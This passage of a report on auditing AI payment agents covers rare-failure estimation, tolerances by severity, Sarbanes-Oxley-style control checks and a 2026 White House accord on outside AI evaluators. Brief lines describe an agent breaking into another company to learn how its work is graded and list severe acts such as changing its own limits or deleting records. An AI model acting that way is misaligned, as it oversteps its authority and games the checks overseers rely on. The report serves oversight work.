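1. Software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word before and after the extra training. It then applies the difference in reverse, and exaggerates it, until the failure is common.
2. The researchers choose how far to exaggerate, using a measure that doesn't require anyone to check outputs. They want many failures, but not so many that the rate levels off.
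3. They count the failures in one batch at that setting, estimate how quickly the rate changes from there, and extrapolate back to the real model.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B, a small model, writes code that compares two secret tokens. It fails if it uses an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. At the chosen setting, it failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or about 12 percent. The real model is 5.5 steps from that setting, and the method assumes that each step divides the failure rate by the same factor. If that factor were 5.5, for example, the real model's estimated failure rate would be about 1 in 100,000.

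Of 41 such estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the rate the researchers measured directly. The estimates needed at most about 1,000 checked runs for rates as low as 1 in 100,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. But the method requires the full word probabilities of both versions of the model, which a company that rents its payment agent normally doesn't have, though the developer does. The method also requires someone to define the failure in advance.

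*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies failures that depend on rare inputs. It estimates how likely each test question is to produce the bad behaviour, even if that behaviour is unlikely. The riskiest questions in a larger set are riskier than those in a smaller one, and the risk rises with the size of the set in a fairly regular pattern. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten riskiest test questions and extend it to the number of questions the model will face in use.

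The method used only 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. That is still a large margin, since a forecast of one leak a year could mean ten. In the main test, the method underestimated the risk of the worst question 34 percent of the time. The forecasts also depend on the questions in use resembling the test questions, and an invoice that a fraudster designed to deceive the agent would not resemble them.

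Two other papers describe more efficient ways to use test runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and concentrate testing on answers whose first words make a failure look more likely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting a rare event into more likely stages. If one run in 100 reaches a first stage, one in 100 of those reaches a second, and one in 100 of those ends in failure, the overall failure rate is one in a million, though no stage is rarer than one in 100. The paper also warns that manipulated or unfamiliar inputs can make such failures much more common when the model is in use.

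An auditor can use a random sample without a theory of how errors arise, but the sample gives little information about rare errors. The new methods give much more, if a pattern continues beyond the range anyone has checked. If the vendor supplied such estimates, a deployer could reasonably use them to choose between two models, but they are too uncertain to justify removing a hard block on a severe act.

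### A proposal for tolerances by severity

A deployer could set a separate tolerance for each level of harm. The scheme below is only a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative:

| Severity | Example | Tolerance | Evidence | If the agent exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and recoverable | Paying a regular supplier twice | 1% of payments | A random sample of 800 payments a month, with at most three errors | Send more invoices to people and find the cause |
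| Serious | Paying the wrong bank account | 1 in 10,000 payments | A daily comparison of every payment with the list of approved accounts | Cut the daily limit until someone has found the cause |
| Severe | Changing its own limit, deleting records, sending out bank details or entering another organization's systems | None, including failed attempts | Hard blocks, regular tests of the blocks and a log of every refused attempt | Suspend every copy of that version of the model |

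Three errors in a sample of 800 payments keep the upper bound on the error rate just under 1 percent, and checking the sample takes about 40 hours a month. For serious errors, software has to compare every payment, because a large enough sample would take three months. Tolerating no serious errors means that the company stops the agent the first time it attempts one. It doesn't mean that the company has shown the rate to be zero, which no test could do.

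The company should judge severity by the cause and by the harm to anyone affected, including people outside the company. The PCAOB asks auditors to consider why a deviation happened, and says that an irregularity calls for a broader inquiry than an error. A $50 entry that hides a discrepancy would therefore count as serious, while a misread invoice for $2,000 might count as minor.

All copies of a model should share one tolerance, so that ten agents can't each use up a full allowance. Whenever the model changes, the agent would go back to a lower daily limit until the company had checked a new sample.

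The scheme's main weakness is that somebody has to list the severe acts in advance. For example, few accounts departments would have listed breaking into another company to find out how it grades their work. Any unauthorized act that isn't on the list should therefore count as severe until a person reviews it and decides otherwise.

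## Who checks that the controls work?

A company that tolerates no severe acts by its agent depends on hard blocks, so someone has to check whether they work. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the rules built on it, management, internal auditors, an external auditor and the board's audit committee take part in checking a large public company's controls. In September 2026, six AI companies promised the White House a similar arrangement for their models.

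### Design and operation

A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect the errors that matter, provided that people and software carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if they do carry it out that way and whoever performs it has the necessary authority and competence. Under the PCAOB's standard for audits of internal control, auditors test both design and operation.

Suppose the payment system rejects every payment above $10,000 all year. The control operates perfectly, but its design is incomplete because an $18,000 invoice can go out as two payments of $9,000. The daily cap of $1.5 million is better designed, but if an administrator lifts it for a busy week in June and forgets to restore it until September, it doesn't operate for about three months.

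An auditor usually tests a control's design with a walkthrough, following one invoice from its arrival to the ledger and asking staff at each step what they do. Testing the control's operation takes evidence from a longer period. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking is never enough by itself. The administrator may sincerely believe that the cap was on all summer, but the log of settings changes would show the gap. Sending a test batch worth $1.6 million would test the cap most directly, but it would only show whether the cap works that day.

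An auditor's opinion on a company's controls applies to one date, normally the last day of the financial year, so a favourable opinion doesn't mean that the controls worked all year. If the company repaired a faulty control in October, and the new version has run long enough to be tested, the auditor can ignore the old version for this opinion. But the auditor also has to audit the year's accounts, and may need to test the old version before relying on it for that purpose.

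### Four groups of checkers

Management must assess the controls first, and must confirm in writing to the external auditor that it has done so and that it is responsible for them. Managers know the controls best, but they have the most to lose from reporting that one has failed.

Internal auditors are employees who test controls that other employees run. The external auditor reads their reports and may use their tests to reduce its own work, depending on how competent and objective the internal auditors are. The PCAOB doesn't allow high competence to make up for low objectivity, or the reverse. It also expects the external auditor to do more of the testing as the risk rises. At the payment agent's company, the external auditor might therefore accept an internal test of the three-way match, but do its own test of who can change suppliers' bank details.

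The external auditor chooses which controls to test based on whether they address the risk of a material error, regardless of whether the company labels them preventive or detective. The auditor should also vary the tests from year to year so that staff can't predict them. Varying the tests would also be useful with an AI agent, since its owner could otherwise tune it to pass a familiar set of invoices.

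The audit committee is made up of board members who are independent of management. Sarbanes-Oxley makes it responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the external auditor, so that the managers under review don't do this themselves. The committee normally doesn't test invoices itself. The auditor also has to judge whether the committee oversees financial reporting properly, which is a little awkward because the committee can replace the auditor. The auditor treats poor oversight as a sign of a material weakness.

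### Is an outside audit worth its cost?

In the 2009 analysis cited by the Center for Audit Quality, companies without an outside audit of controls restated their accounts at a 46 percent higher rate than companies with one. If 5 in 100 audited companies restated their accounts, about 7 in 100 of the others would have done so. The companies without this audit tend to be smaller, which may explain part of the difference. But auditors also find errors that would otherwise stay hidden, which can increase restatements and make the audit look less useful than it is. Comparing companies just above and just below the size at which the audit becomes compulsory would remove much of the effect of company size, but it would not correct for the errors that only an audit reveals.

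Olken's road-building experiment chose villages for audits at random, so the audited and unaudited villages were comparable. Audits reduced missing spending, but the auditors checked the spending itself rather than the controls over it.

Suppose an outside test of the payment agent's controls costs $100,000 a year. At the error and recovery rates used earlier, paying first and checking later loses $1.45 per invoice, or $174,000 a year. A test that reduced this loss by a third would save only $58,000. But if the test also found a missing block that created a 1 percent yearly chance of losing a whole month's payments, $20 million, repairing it would save an expected $200,000 a year. On these invented numbers, the outside test is worth its cost only if it finds a rare and serious weakness, which a small sample of ordinary payments probably won't reveal.

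### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Its text, as reproduced in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, commits each company to four layers of "controls and audits". They resemble the Sarbanes-Oxley arrangement closely:

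| | Public company under Sarbanes-Oxley | AI developer under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Controls over financial reporting | Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking other systems |
| Inside check | Management's yearly assessment, often with tests by internal auditors | An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure that problems get fixed |
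| Outside check | An independent auditor, at most large companies | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
| Board | An independent audit committee | An independent committee that receives the reports |
| Test standard | The PCAOB's standard and a recognized framework such as COSO's | None yet |
| Deadline | Every annual report | None in the original text |
| Penalty | Fines, and prison for executives who knowingly certify a false report | None |

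Business Standard notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and the text says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Trump called it morally binding.

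The accord also doesn't clearly require anyone to evaluate the design of the controls. The internal team and the outside evaluator are both supposed to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", which, read literally, covers only their operation. If a developer intends only to record its agents' connections to outside systems and never to block them, an evaluator could truthfully report that the control works, though a good evaluator would also criticize the design.

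### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic has published the most detail about its outside evaluators. In September, before the accord, its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership with the consulting firm. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

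Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what was removed. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs approval to publish.

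Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The PCAOB's standard requires an auditor to withdraw or decline to give an opinion if the scope of the work is restricted. METR may not need customer data to judge most risks, but the lack of architectural details could matter more. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share those details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it, so the company under examination still makes that judgment.

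OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

The government has set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). By mid-October the task force had told AI developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

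On 3 December, task force members and representatives of the companies agreed on the dates that the accord had lacked. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's summary:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
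| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, which is still nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The order of the dates is odd because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to test against. Any new controls will also have run for only a few weeks by the end of January, so the board committees can learn whether the controls are well designed, but not much about how they operate.

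### Who audits the auditors?

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules for assessors. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't specify who may carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might accept a narrow scope or test controls it helped design, and customers could mistake its favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and independent reviews of assessors' work.

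Her objection could be right even though she has an interest in the outcome. Accenture's $1 billion investment shows why the definition of independence matters. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet that definition, since it is a large company with many other clients. But a financial auditor that planned to invest that much in a partnership with a client would struggle to convince anyone that it was independent.

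The developers also choose their evaluators. A public company's audit committee chooses its auditor too, but the auditor has to follow the PCAOB's rules and submit to its inspections. No comparable body inspects AI evaluators under the accord. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. METR's eventual terms suggest that Anthropic gave up much of this control, at least for one evaluator. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

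Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

In the accord's defence, shared standards usually follow practice. COSO published its framework ten years before Sarbanes-Oxley required companies to report on their controls, and the PCAOB adopted its current standard for auditing them in 2007, five years after the act. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. If regulators fixed the rules now, they might require tests that turn out to be useless. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian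 Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

The defence works better for technical methods than for conflicts of interest. Nobody needs years of experience with AI to know that an evaluator shouldn't grade controls it designed. The history of accounting also supports the defence only partly, because COSO's voluntary framework already existed when the frauds at Enron and WorldCom took place.

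### When the agent changes after the test

Agents pose a further problem even for a competent and independent auditor, because a change of model, prompt or tool can make last quarter's test obsolete. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether the key people who perform a control have changed. Changing an agent's model is like replacing the whole accounts department at once while keeping the same logins.

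Auditors often test a control during the year and then update their conclusion at year-end. When the risk is low, they may only need to ask staff whether anything has changed. Relying on the staff's answer is unsafe for an agent, because the vendor may have changed the model without the staff noticing.

Samples also become less informative if the auditor spreads them over several versions. Suppose the payment agent's model changes every quarter, and the auditor checks 59 payments from the whole year and finds no errors. Only about 15 of them come from each version, and 15 clean payments rule out only failure rates above about 18 percent for that version. Checking 59 from each version would take about 12 hours in total, which is manageable. If the model changes three weeks before year-end, the auditor still has about 7,500 payments from the new version to choose from, but only one monthly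 reconciliation if the agent prepares those too. If the vendor allows it, the company could avoid this by postponing non-urgent changes until January.

Not every change requires repeating every test. A deployer could use a scheme like this one:

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model | A fixed set of difficult invoices before release, then a new sample of live payments |
| The prompt | The same set of invoices, plus cases that the new wording should affect |
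| A tool or access right | Whether the agent can now get around a limit, then whether the system still refuses forbidden actions |
| A setting in the fixed code, such as the match tolerance | One invoice on each side of the new threshold |

The auditor needs records to know which of these tests were due. The company should keep a dated list of every version of the model, prompt, tools, access rights and policy documents, along with who approved each change and the results of the tests that followed. Each payment's log entry should include the versions in use. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether an error in August came from the current agent or an earlier version.

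The logs also have to last until the audit. If the vendor deletes them after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in January will find nothing from before December. The company should keep the original invoices, orders and receipts along with the agent's output, so that the auditor can repeat the match without the agent. The auditor may be unable to rerun the old model, or may get a different answer from it.

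The AICPA, the professional body of US accountants, now offers a joint service with AIUC, which certifies AI agents. Desai reports that the service combines an accountant's examination of controls with technical tests of agents, repeated every quarter. A quarterly schedule alone could leave a change untested for almost three months, during which the payment agent makes about 30,000 payments. The company should also retest after every change it knows about. It should keep the quarterly test because that may reveal an update the vendor never announced.
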